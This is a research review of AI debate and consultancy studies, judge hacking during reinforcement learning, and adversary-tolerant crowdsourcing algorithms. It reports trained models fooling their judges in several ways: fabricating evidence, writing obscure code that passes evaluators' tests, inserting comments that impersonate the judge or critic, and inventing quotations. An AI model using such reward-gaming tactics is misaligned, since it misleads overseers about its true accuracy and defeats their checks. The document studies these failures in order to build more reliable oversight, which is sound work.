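*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about Covid-19, and its average results don't show large differences beneath them. The study had 68 judges, half with mainstream views about Covid and half with sceptical ones. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o supplied the arguments and had access to relevant sources. The judges answered once, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448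 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

Consultancy seemed to do almost nothing. Accuracy was 61.4% before it and 60.0% after. But combining Rahman and colleagues' subgroups according to which answer the consultant had to defend gives a very different picture:

| Consultant's assigned answer | Judges who agreed with it before | Judges who agreed with it after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
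| Wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

The consultant gained about as much support for wrong answers as for correct ones. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, only 49.3% still held it at the end. Among judges with mainstream views, 39.5% did.

Overall accuracy stayed flat because the consultant was wrong in about half the sessions. If it had been right 90% of the time and just as persuasive, judges would have finished with an accuracy of about 79%. That is higher than the 70.1% they reached after debates in the same study, so consultancy would look like the better protocol, even though judges would still have accepted 63% of the wrong answers the consultant defended.

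In the debates, one debater always argued for the wrong answer, yet the share of judges who chose that answer fell from 36.8% to 29.9%. When someone argued for a wrong answer and nobody replied, support for it rose by about 24 points. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that an opponent protects people from being misled.

The protection was incomplete. Between 12% and 20% of the judges who began with the right answer still switched to the wrong one after debate, depending on how confident they had been, compared with between 27% and 41% after consultancy. Debate corrected 61.5% of the judges who started out wrong with low confidence, but only a third of those who started out wrong with high confidence. These subgroups are small, but the pattern fits Irving and colleagues' worry about lies that the judge already believes.

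### Newer debaters and weaker judges

GPT-4o is now an old model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose a statement, read one debate of three short rounds, and chose again.

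Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance. This matches the Covid study's averages, but the comparison slightly favors debate because its judges started ten points lower than the consultancy judges and so had more mistakes to correct. They also finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The flat average for consultancy could hide steering in both directions, as in the Covid study, because Carro and colleagues' consultants also argued for true statements in some sessions and false ones in others.

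Models were much less consistent judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing between two statements.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its initial belief after hearing both sides. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief. An evaluator who measured one model's error rates would learn little about another's, even with the same debates.

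### Rhetoric that nobody answered

In those two studies, the experimenters didn't tell the debaters to use any particular kind of rhetoric. Liu and colleagues did. Language models first wrote a plain debate about each of four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's case using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, where the debater keeps returning to facts from its opening statement
- a repeated logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma
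- technical or legal jargon that adds no information
- extra length and supporting detail

Half of the rewrites went to the side accusing the culprit and half to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the original story, and earned a small bonus for picking the side accusing the culprit.

The overall shift of 8.6 points towards the manipulated side has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant. The study was too small to show which technique works best, or even that any particular one works.

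The counts that Liu and colleagues report imply that participants were right about 51% of the time with or without manipulation. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that rhetoric had no effect.

Liu and colleagues don't report the effect separately for the correct and incorrect sides, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate, 174 sided with the manipulated debater and 153 named the culprit. If about half of them saw each kind of debate, as the design intended, the results come out roughly as follows:

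| Side that used the rhetoric | Chose that side without manipulation | Chose that side with manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing the culprit | 51% | 60% |
| Accusing an innocent suspect | 49% | 57% |

Rhetoric raised acceptance of the right answer by about nine points and of the wrong answer by about eight. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the experimenters had each side use rhetoric equally often. A debater arguing only for wrong answers would produce only the second effect.

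Two other results from the study show that being hard to steer and being accurate are different skills. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side used manipulative rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at naming the culprit (52% against 51%). They presumably also discounted manipulative arguments that were right. Participants who explained their decision by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for others, though most of them had read one of the two easier stories. Yet when one side used manipulative rhetoric, they chose that side 69% of the time.

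Keeping only the confident verdicts isn't a dependable fix either. It worked in Carro and colleagues' study, where human judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In Liu and colleagues' study, the most confident participants were right less than half the time, and more confident participants were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side.

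This study is seriously limited as evidence about lying and refuting because the opponent never got to respond to the rhetoric. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's case, they kept the other side's turns exactly as they were in the plain debate, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. The study shows that rhetoric can sway judges when the rebuttal was written for a different argument, which is a much weaker finding than that it can sway them when a live opponent responds.

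Speaking order also had a larger effect than any of the techniques. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, 71% of participants chose the first speaker. That fell to 67% when the first speaker used manipulative rhetoric and to 50% when the second speaker used it. So, compared with the plain debates, the rhetoric helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people read a plain debate, so the 71% may be too high by chance, but the average shift in the main result still shouldn't be taken as what every debater would gain.

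Because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had worked on AI judges, the 8.6 points also overestimate what a typical piece of jargon does to a reader. They may be a better estimate of the effect of a debater that tests its arguments on model judges and keeps the ones that work, as Khan and colleagues' best-of-N debaters roughly did. The arguments that Liu and colleagues selected using models moved people in the same direction as the models.

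### When a critic lowers false positives

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a live opponent, but not a deliberate liar. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic read the solution and decided for itself whether to agree. The weaker judge could see the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

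The critic cut the judge's false positives on three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference on the other two. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Debate raised the score by 14.0 points on one coding pairing (7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge) and by 14.0 and 15.7 points on the two logic pairings.

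In all the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was after seeing only the solution. The judge also checked what the critic said instead of just reporting it.

In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and its presence seemed to make the judge check solutions less often. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had verified the solution. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% in the consultancy formats to 16–31% with a critic. This explanation is plausible but far from established, because it rests on only five pairings.

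Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This doesn't fit well with the idea that debate works because repeated questioning exposes a lie. These judges benefited instead from a second opinion from a model that was better at spotting mistakes. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap to debate on the two coding pairings where the researchers tried it. Rebuttals might still matter during training, which the experiment didn't cover.

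The drop in false positives was measured on honest mistakes. The proposer was defending its own attempt at the problem, and the critic was free to agree with it. Neither was assigned to make the judge accept a particular wrong solution. The result may not hold for a proposer that has learned which wrong solutions look right to the critic.

On the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's. Most of the critic's mistakes were wrong solutions it had endorsed, and a judge who follows the critic will tend to accept those too. Replacing the critic would therefore change the judge's false-positive rate, even if the judge and the proposer stayed the same.

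## How a judge's error rates change when a model is trained against it

In most experiments so far, the debaters argued without having learned anything about the judge. But a model trained against a particular judge gets thousands of chances to learn what that judge accepts.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm has no other information about which answers are correct. If the judge accepts wrong answers of a certain kind, the model starts giving more of them, and the judge's false-positive rate goes up even though the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call it judge hacking when a trained model exploits its judge's systematic errors in this way.

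A judge's mistakes harm training most on hard questions. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If the model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question and the judge mistakenly accepts one, that answer scores about +2.5. On an easy question where the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer scores only about +0.5. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small models against judges on easy and hard mathematics questions. The models exploited the judges only on the hard ones.

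The judges could see the reference answer, but some still accepted strings that weren't answers at all, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers tested 14 such flaws to see which one a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model already produced each string by how often the judge wrongly accepted it (the false-positive rate). The largest product identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The highest false-positive rate alone identified it in only 6.

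A calibration set made from the starting model's answers would probably miss these flaws, because only 19 of the base model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 patterns. On the model's ordinary answers, the six judges that Lyu and colleagues measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR) of 93% to 99%. The patterns were so rare that the researchers had to add them to the model's fine-tuning data before any exploitation occurred. The experiment therefore shows what training does once a model has found a flaw, but not how often a model would find one by itself.

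### Human evaluators

People can be fooled this way too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used rewards that imitated human approval to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer reading-comprehension questions and one to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Those judging the reading answers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the programmers judging the code had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

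| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Overall, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the models became barely more accurate.

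The reading model learned to invent evidence and to argue for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program was easy for evaluators to recognize as wrong.

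The models learned from a substitute for human judgment rather than from these evaluators' verdicts, and the answers it wrongly rewarded also fooled people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. The models are now very old, and people with more time might have done better, but this is still direct evidence that training can raise human judges' false-positive rates.

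### A fixed judge, with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tracked an AI judge's errors while training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against it on competition mathematics problems. They used the known answers only for measurement. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with frozen weights. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon overtook the judge.

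In the baseline runs, the model (Alice) faced the judge alone. In the debate runs, a critic (Bob) read Alice's solution and wrote a critique, with a limit of between 50 and 150 words. Bob's reward was the share of votes that Alice lost. The same model played both parts and learned from both.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four cells of a two-by-two table into one number:

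MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. For example, a judge that accepts 540 of 600 correct answers and 80 of 400 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.71. If it starts accepting 160 of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.53.

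The MCC fell steadily when Alice faced the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer with Bob. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the answer key. The two-point difference comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

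After the peak, Alice's accuracy declined when she trained alone but held up when she trained with Bob. This matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't simply stop training there.

A falling MCC doesn't prove that the judge's error rates have changed, because the MCC also depends on how many answers are correct. The judge in the example above would have an MCC of 0.56 instead of 0.71 on a model that was right 90% of the time, with the same TPR and FPR. But in the baseline runs, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. If the rates were fixed and the TPR was higher than the FPR, a less accurate model would get fewer acceptances, so at least one of the rates must have gone up.

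Alice had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its weights did not change during training, but the way it checked solutions did.

These tricks also carried over to new questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the data, its ability to convince the judge generalised better than its ability to do the mathematics. They suggest that a judge's flaws are similar across questions, whereas each question may need different mathematics. Testing a model on new questions therefore doesn't prevent an inflated score if the model trained against the same judge.

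Several other fixes failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than asking about one solution at a time. Making Alice write numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary experiments, using a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic.

### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob, who critiques Alice's solutions, is rewarded when the judge rejects one, whether or not it is wrong. In early experiments without a word limit, the judge was biased towards long answers, so Bob's critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players.

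The word limit prevented the collapse but didn't make Bob honest. He still used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws. Another experiment used a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. This judge was easily swayed, and Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness. A word limit also has a drawback, since some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

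Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the solver became more accurate while the critic fooled a weaker judge with spurious criticisms. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language. When it had the last word, it first said that a solution looked correct, then attacked it once the solver could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solver may have kept improving because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, even when it would probably reject both.

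This kind of hacking lowers the measured score instead. Suppose a judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones during calibration, but a critic has since reduced its acceptance of correct answers to 60%. If a model is right 60% of the time, the judge would accept only 44% of its answers, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates would give an estimated accuracy of 34%.

False rejections can affect the trained model as well as its score. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares a judge's errors and finds that the ones a model picks up during training are the false rejections that follow a pattern. If a judge tends to doubt one kind of correct answer, the model can learn to refuse to give it. Using a jury of judges who share the doubt doesn't solve the problem.

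### False-positive rates in twelve pairs of models

The MCC shows that a judge is getting worse but doesn't give the error rates that a correction needs. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the false-positive rate directly. The experiment used twelve pairings of two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with eight judges. The models trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and there was no critic. For each pair, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then counted how many wrong answers passed the same threshold later.

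The false-positive rate rose in all twelve pairs. These are six of them:

| Judge | Model in training | FPR before training | FPR in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 45% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% |

The 54% is probably a little too high. Wang checked 50 answers from that pairing that the judge had accepted but the marking program had marked wrong, and 12 were correct answers that the program had misread. The program made far fewer mistakes in the other pairings checked.

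Meanwhile, no pair gained more than 4 points of accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over its runs, and several became much less accurate. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. Rewarding the larger model according to the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with the answer key.

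Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary wrong solutions, written fluently. In one, a model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted this answer, and a filter for strange strings would not have caught it.

Kenton and colleagues described judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it rewards. Wang asked whether this gap in ability matters, or only the judge's quality. Wang measured quality by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC before training were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap in ability was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge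 with the larger advantage in ability over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

This is weak evidence that the gap doesn't matter. With only twelve pairs, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. In eleven of the pairs, the judge was at least as large as the model, but scalable oversight is meant for the opposite situation. The judge in the remaining pair was smaller but solved the problems about as well as the model did. The study has a single author and covers one easy dataset, and Wang ran each pair only two to four times. The judges also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first.

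These results give good reason not to choose a judge by size alone. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three different families ended up with false-positive rates of 47%, 76% and 89% against the same model.

Wrong answers that a model learned from one judge sometimes fooled another. Wang showed Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers learned from the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, but those learned from the two stronger judges fooled it some of the time. Wang also reports that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found errors that transferred between families of judges. Adding a second judge after training may therefore help, but its errors may not be independent of the first judge's.

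The problem can also arise without training. Zhou got the same pattern in code and competition mathematics with best-of-N selection, the method Khan and colleagues used to make their debaters more persuasive. Zhou also notes that the judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most one minus that accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points by fooling the judge, while one that is right 33% of the time can gain up to 67. Scores can therefore be inflated most on the hardest tasks, where people most need help with judging.

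### A judge that mostly held up

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a much better result. Their judge gives a probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted the judge once, using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze it and trained Qwen3-1.7B against it for 100 steps. The model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same gain as from training on the answer key. During training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by an average of 7.4 points, and the researchers saw no sign of hacking.

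The judge had about fifteen times as many parameters as the model, but this size difference can't be the whole explanation. Wang's Qwen2.5 7B judge had the same advantage over the 0.5B model, and its false-positive rate still nearly tripled. The training methods also differed, and 100 steps may have been too few for the model to find the judge's flaws. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, so an independent replication would be valuable.

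Even this judge did worse on difficult material. When the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge rated answers 28% likely to be correct on average, but only 17% were correct. Using those probabilities to estimate the model's accuracy would have overstated it by 11 percentage points.

### Scoring a trained model with old error rates

The rates that Wang measured can be used to illustrate how badly an old calibration can mislead, although Wang does not report this example. It uses the 0.5B model and the Qwen2.5 7B judge, which was fooled the least of all the judges. The model answered 33% of held-out questions correctly both before training and after 150 steps. The example assumes that the judge accepts 80% of correct answers throughout, although Wang fixed that rate only at the start.

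| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 33% | 33% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% (assumed) |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 47% |
| Answers the judge accepts | 37% | 58% |
| Accuracy after correction with the old rates | 33% | 65% |

After training, the judge accepts 0.80 × 0.33 + 0.47 × 0.67 = 0.58 of the answers, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates gives

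(0.58 − 0.16) / (0.80 − 0.16) = 0.65

The model's accuracy appears to have doubled, but the model has not become better at mathematics. The raw acceptance rate is 25 points too high, and correcting it increases the error to 32 points.

Wang also measured how often this judge accepted the model's answers to held-out questions, and the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%. The final rate matches the illustration's partly by luck. The starting rate is ten points higher than the illustration's, and the held-out rates come from the model's single most likely answer to each question, while the false-positive rates come from randomly sampled answers.

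With a worse judge, the formula fails more obviously. If the false-positive rate rises from 45% to 99%, as it did for the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge, and everything else stays as above, the formula gives a corrected accuracy of 136%. That error is easy to notice because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the earlier figure of 65% looks like the result of a successful training run.

### What a calibration made before training is good for

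The old error rates describe how the judge handles the starting model's answers. They can't be used to score the trained model, measure how much it has improved, or decide when to stop training unless someone labels a sample of the trained model's answers and finds that the rates haven't changed.

Error rates measured before training are still useful for choosing a judge. In Wang's experiment, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally more robust. But accuracy on ordinary answers can be a bad guide to robustness. Lyu and colleagues tested one judge alongside a version of it fine-tuned for checking answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), yet models exploited it in all three runs on hard questions and exploited the original in only one.

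Measuring the judge and the starting model together, as Lyu and colleagues did, can also show which flaw to fix first, but it is less useful for predicting which flaw the model will exploit later. In four of the six runs where they had planted two flaws, the model first exploited the flaw whose trick it produced more often, although the judge accepted the other trick more often. In three of those four runs, the model had switched to the other trick by the end of training. Once the first trick appeared in most of the model's answers, the trick that the judge accepted more often had the advantage.

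A judge's overall acceptance rate can sometimes show that its old error rates are out of date. If the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones, its overall acceptance rate must be between 16% and 80%, apart from sampling error, whatever share of the model's answers are correct. An acceptance rate of 91% would therefore show that at least one of those rates had changed. The 58% in the illustration is well within the range, so it would not reveal a change.

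## Crowdsourcing methods that tolerate adversarial labelers

If training has made a judge's old error rates useless, an evaluator could try to estimate new ones from the agreement among several judges. The Dawid–Skene model does this, but it can fail completely when one debater has persuaded several judges of the same wrong answers.

Crowdsourcing researchers have worked on a similar problem for years. Companies collect labels and reviews from strangers online, some of whom click at random, give every item the same label or coordinate to post fake reviews. Several methods can still extract accurate labels under certain conditions.

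### Honest and adversarial labelers

These methods assume that a crowd contains honest and adversarial labelers, and that nobody knows who is which. Honest labelers can be inaccurate, but on average they must do better than guessing. In the simplest version, the one-coin model, each honest labeler's chance of being right is the same for every item, and their mistakes are independent of everyone else's.

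Adversarial labelers can answer in any way, and they can be right most of the time. They can agree on their answers beforehand, and some methods allow them to see the honest labels first.

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, call workers adversarial if their labels don't follow the honest model, whatever their motive. This includes a lazy worker who marks everything as positive. In three real datasets they examined, about 30%, 17% and 9% of workers gave every item the same label.

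The fixed-error assumption therefore still has to hold for honest labelers. Only the adversarial ones are free to break it.

### Penalties for disagreement

If most labelers are honest and better than chance, people who often disagree with everyone else are suspicious. Jagabathula and colleagues turned this idea into a "soft-penalty" algorithm for questions with two possible answers:

1. Set aside the items on which everyone agreed, because they don't help to tell labelers apart.
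2. On each remaining item, divide one penalty point equally among the people who said yes and another among the people who said no. If eight said yes and two said no, each yes costs 1/8 of a point and each no costs 1/2.
3. Average each labeler's penalties over the disputed items they labeled.
4. Remove the labeler with the highest average, recalculate, and repeat until a chosen number of people are gone. Then run a majority vote or the Dawid–Skene model on the labels that remain.

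Jagabathula and colleagues worked out when this catches adversaries who always say yes. The share of honest labelers, multiplied by their average accuracy, must be more than one half. If 70% of labelers are honest, they need an average accuracy above about 71%. Otherwise, when the right answer is no, the honest labelers who answer correctly usually won't outnumber everyone who says yes.

The honest majority also has to be larger when yes is more often the right answer, because the people who always say yes are then more accurate. If yes were always right, the algorithm would penalise honest people for their mistakes and leave the adversaries alone, which would be reasonable because the adversaries would make no mistakes.

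When these conditions hold and the experimenter assigns items at random, the share of always-yes labelers who escape detection falls towards zero as the crowd grows. The number of items each person labels must also grow, but only with the logarithm of the crowd's size.

### A few colluders who label everything

An honest majority in the crowd doesn't guarantee an honest majority on each item. Suppose 100 honest labelers, who never make mistakes, each label 10 of 200 items, so that every item gets five honest labels. Six colluders label all 200 items wrongly. They make up less than 6% of the crowd but win every vote six to five.

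The soft penalty makes this worse because it penalizes honest people 1/5 of a point per label and colluders only 1/6, so the algorithm removes honest people first. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that in situations like this one, majority voting gets every item wrong, and so does the Dawid–Skene loop if it starts from the majority's answers.

Their "hard-penalty" algorithm is designed for colluders of this kind. On each disputed item, it gives one whole point to someone who said yes and another to someone who said no, choosing these people to spread the points as evenly as possible over the whole crowd. It does this by minimising the sum of d(d + 1)/2 over all labelers, where d is a labeler's number of points, so a tenth point for one person adds more to the sum than a first point for someone else. The algorithm adds up each labeler's points without averaging them.

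In the example, the algorithm can spread the 200 points for correct answers over 100 honest people, who get two each. The 200 points for wrong answers have to go to six colluders, who get 33 or 34 each. For each item, the algorithm compares the two people who received its points and accepts the answer of the one with the lower total, which gets all 200 items right.

Cleverer colluders could cause more errors, but only up to a limit. If the honest labelers are perfect, k adversaries cannot make the algorithm wrong on more items than the combined points of the 2k honest labelers with the most points, where points are calculated from the honest labels alone. For the six colluders, the limit is 12 × 2 = 24 of the 200 items. Jagabathula and colleagues also show that some strategy would make the algorithm wrong on at least five.

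This guarantee becomes much weaker when honest people make mistakes. If 10 of the 100 honest labelers were unreliable, the limit would rise to at least 44 items. The proof doesn't cover the usual case, in which every honest person is occasionally wrong.

### What no algorithm can prevent

If an honest labeler is paired with an adversary who gives the opposite answer to every item, their labels don't show which of them is honest, so any algorithm that uses only the labels has to guess.

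Jagabathula and colleagues extend this to larger crowds. A group of k adversaries can target the largest set of items whose honest labelers total no more than k, and imitate those labelers with the answers reversed. In the worst case, every algorithm that knows nothing else about the labelers or items will then get at least half of that set wrong.

If every honest labeler answers every item, as in a small panel, this minimum damage is zero as long as honest labelers outnumber adversaries. It jumps to half of all items once the two groups are the same size. In a large crowd where each item has r honest labels, the damage increases more gradually, and k adversaries can always spoil at least about k/(2r) items.

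### Does removing people help?

Jagabathula and colleagues tested their filters on five real datasets, including judgments about whether a tweet was positive and whether a document was relevant to a topic. Using the hard penalty to remove up to ten workers raised the accuracy of majority voting by an average of 2.9 percentage points. A version of the Dawid–Skene method gained 2.7 points on average, mostly because its accuracy on one dataset rose from 70.2% to 81.2%.

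Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the best result from removing between one and ten workers. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know how many to remove. Across these choices, the hard penalty matched or improved the original accuracy in 70% of cases and lowered it in the other 30%.

Removing suspected adversaries can seriously reduce accuracy when they are consistently wrong. In their 2014 paper *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman simulated 100 workers, of whom about 30 always gave the wrong answer and tended to label many items. Removing the 15 workers with the worst penalties increased the Dawid–Skene method's mistakes by 49%. The method had been reversing the adversaries' answers, which gives the correct label when a worker is always wrong and there are only two possible answers.

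### Five labelers, two of them colluding

The penalties above depend on how often each labeler disagrees with the rest. Comparing labelers two at a time can also show who is colluding with whom.

Take three honest labelers, A, B and C, who are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of questions with two possible answers. Add two colluders, D and E, who are right 60% of the time and always give the same answer as each other. The five label a very large number of questions, with these rates of agreement:

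| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 74% | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| B | 74% | – | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| C | 66% | 62% | – | 54% | 54% |
| D | 58% | 56% | 54% | – | 100% |
| E | 58% | 56% | 54% | 100% | – |

*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) turns such figures into confidence intervals for workers' error rates, assuming that workers don't collude and that tasks are equally hard. To allow for collusion, the earlier equation for agreement between two labelers needs an extra term. Write a for the rate of agreement and call 2 × accuracy − 1 a labeler's skill, which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. Then

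2a − 1 = (first labeler's skill) × (second labeler's skill) + 4c

Here c is the covariance between the two labelers' chances of being wrong, which is positive if they tend to be wrong on the same questions. An honest labeler has the same chance of being wrong on every question, so c is zero between an honest labeler and anyone else, including a colluder. D can therefore coordinate its errors with E's but not with A's.

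To find the honest group, pick three labelers, suppose they are honest, and see whether everyone else's figures make sense.

The agreement rates among A, B and C again give skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Doubling D's agreement rate with each of them and subtracting one gives 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing each result by the other labeler's skill gives 0.2 every time, so all three comparisons put D's accuracy at 60%. The same is true of E. If D and E had answered independently, they would have agreed 52% of the time, but they agreed 100% of the time. All the other pairs' agreement rates are consistent with independent answers, so the collusion must be between D and E.

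Testing A, B and D together gives skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which are correct because D isn't colluding with A or B. But if D were honest, E's skill would have to be 1/0.2 = 5, and skill can't be higher than 1. Any group that includes only one of the colluders fails in this way.

Finally, if A, D and E were the honest labelers, D and E would appear to be perfect, and A's accuracy would appear to be 58%, or a skill of 0.16. B's agreement with A would then require B to have a skill of 0.48/0.16 = 3, which is also impossible. Groups with B or C in place of A fail too, so A, B and C are the only group of three who can all be honest.

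A majority vote of all five labelers is right 80% of the time. Identifying D and E and dropping their votes raises that to 90%. The simple version of the Dawid–Skene loop, with one accuracy per labeler, is right only 60% of the time, because it ends up treating D and E as almost perfect and accepts their answers.

But the table would be identical if D and E were perfect labelers, who agree because they are both right, and A, B and C were colluders with accuracies of 58%, 56% and 54%. The search rejected this explanation only because of the assumption that at least three of the five labelers were honest.

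### Recovering error rates when almost half may collude

In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) use the covariance term to build a general method. They assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n labelers are honest and that each honest labeler is right more than half the time. The others can make any mistakes, including perfectly coordinated ones.

The algorithm works much like the search in the example:

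1. For each pair of labelers, calculate how often they agreed on the questions they both answered.
2. Pick three labelers, suppose they are honest, and solve for their error rates.
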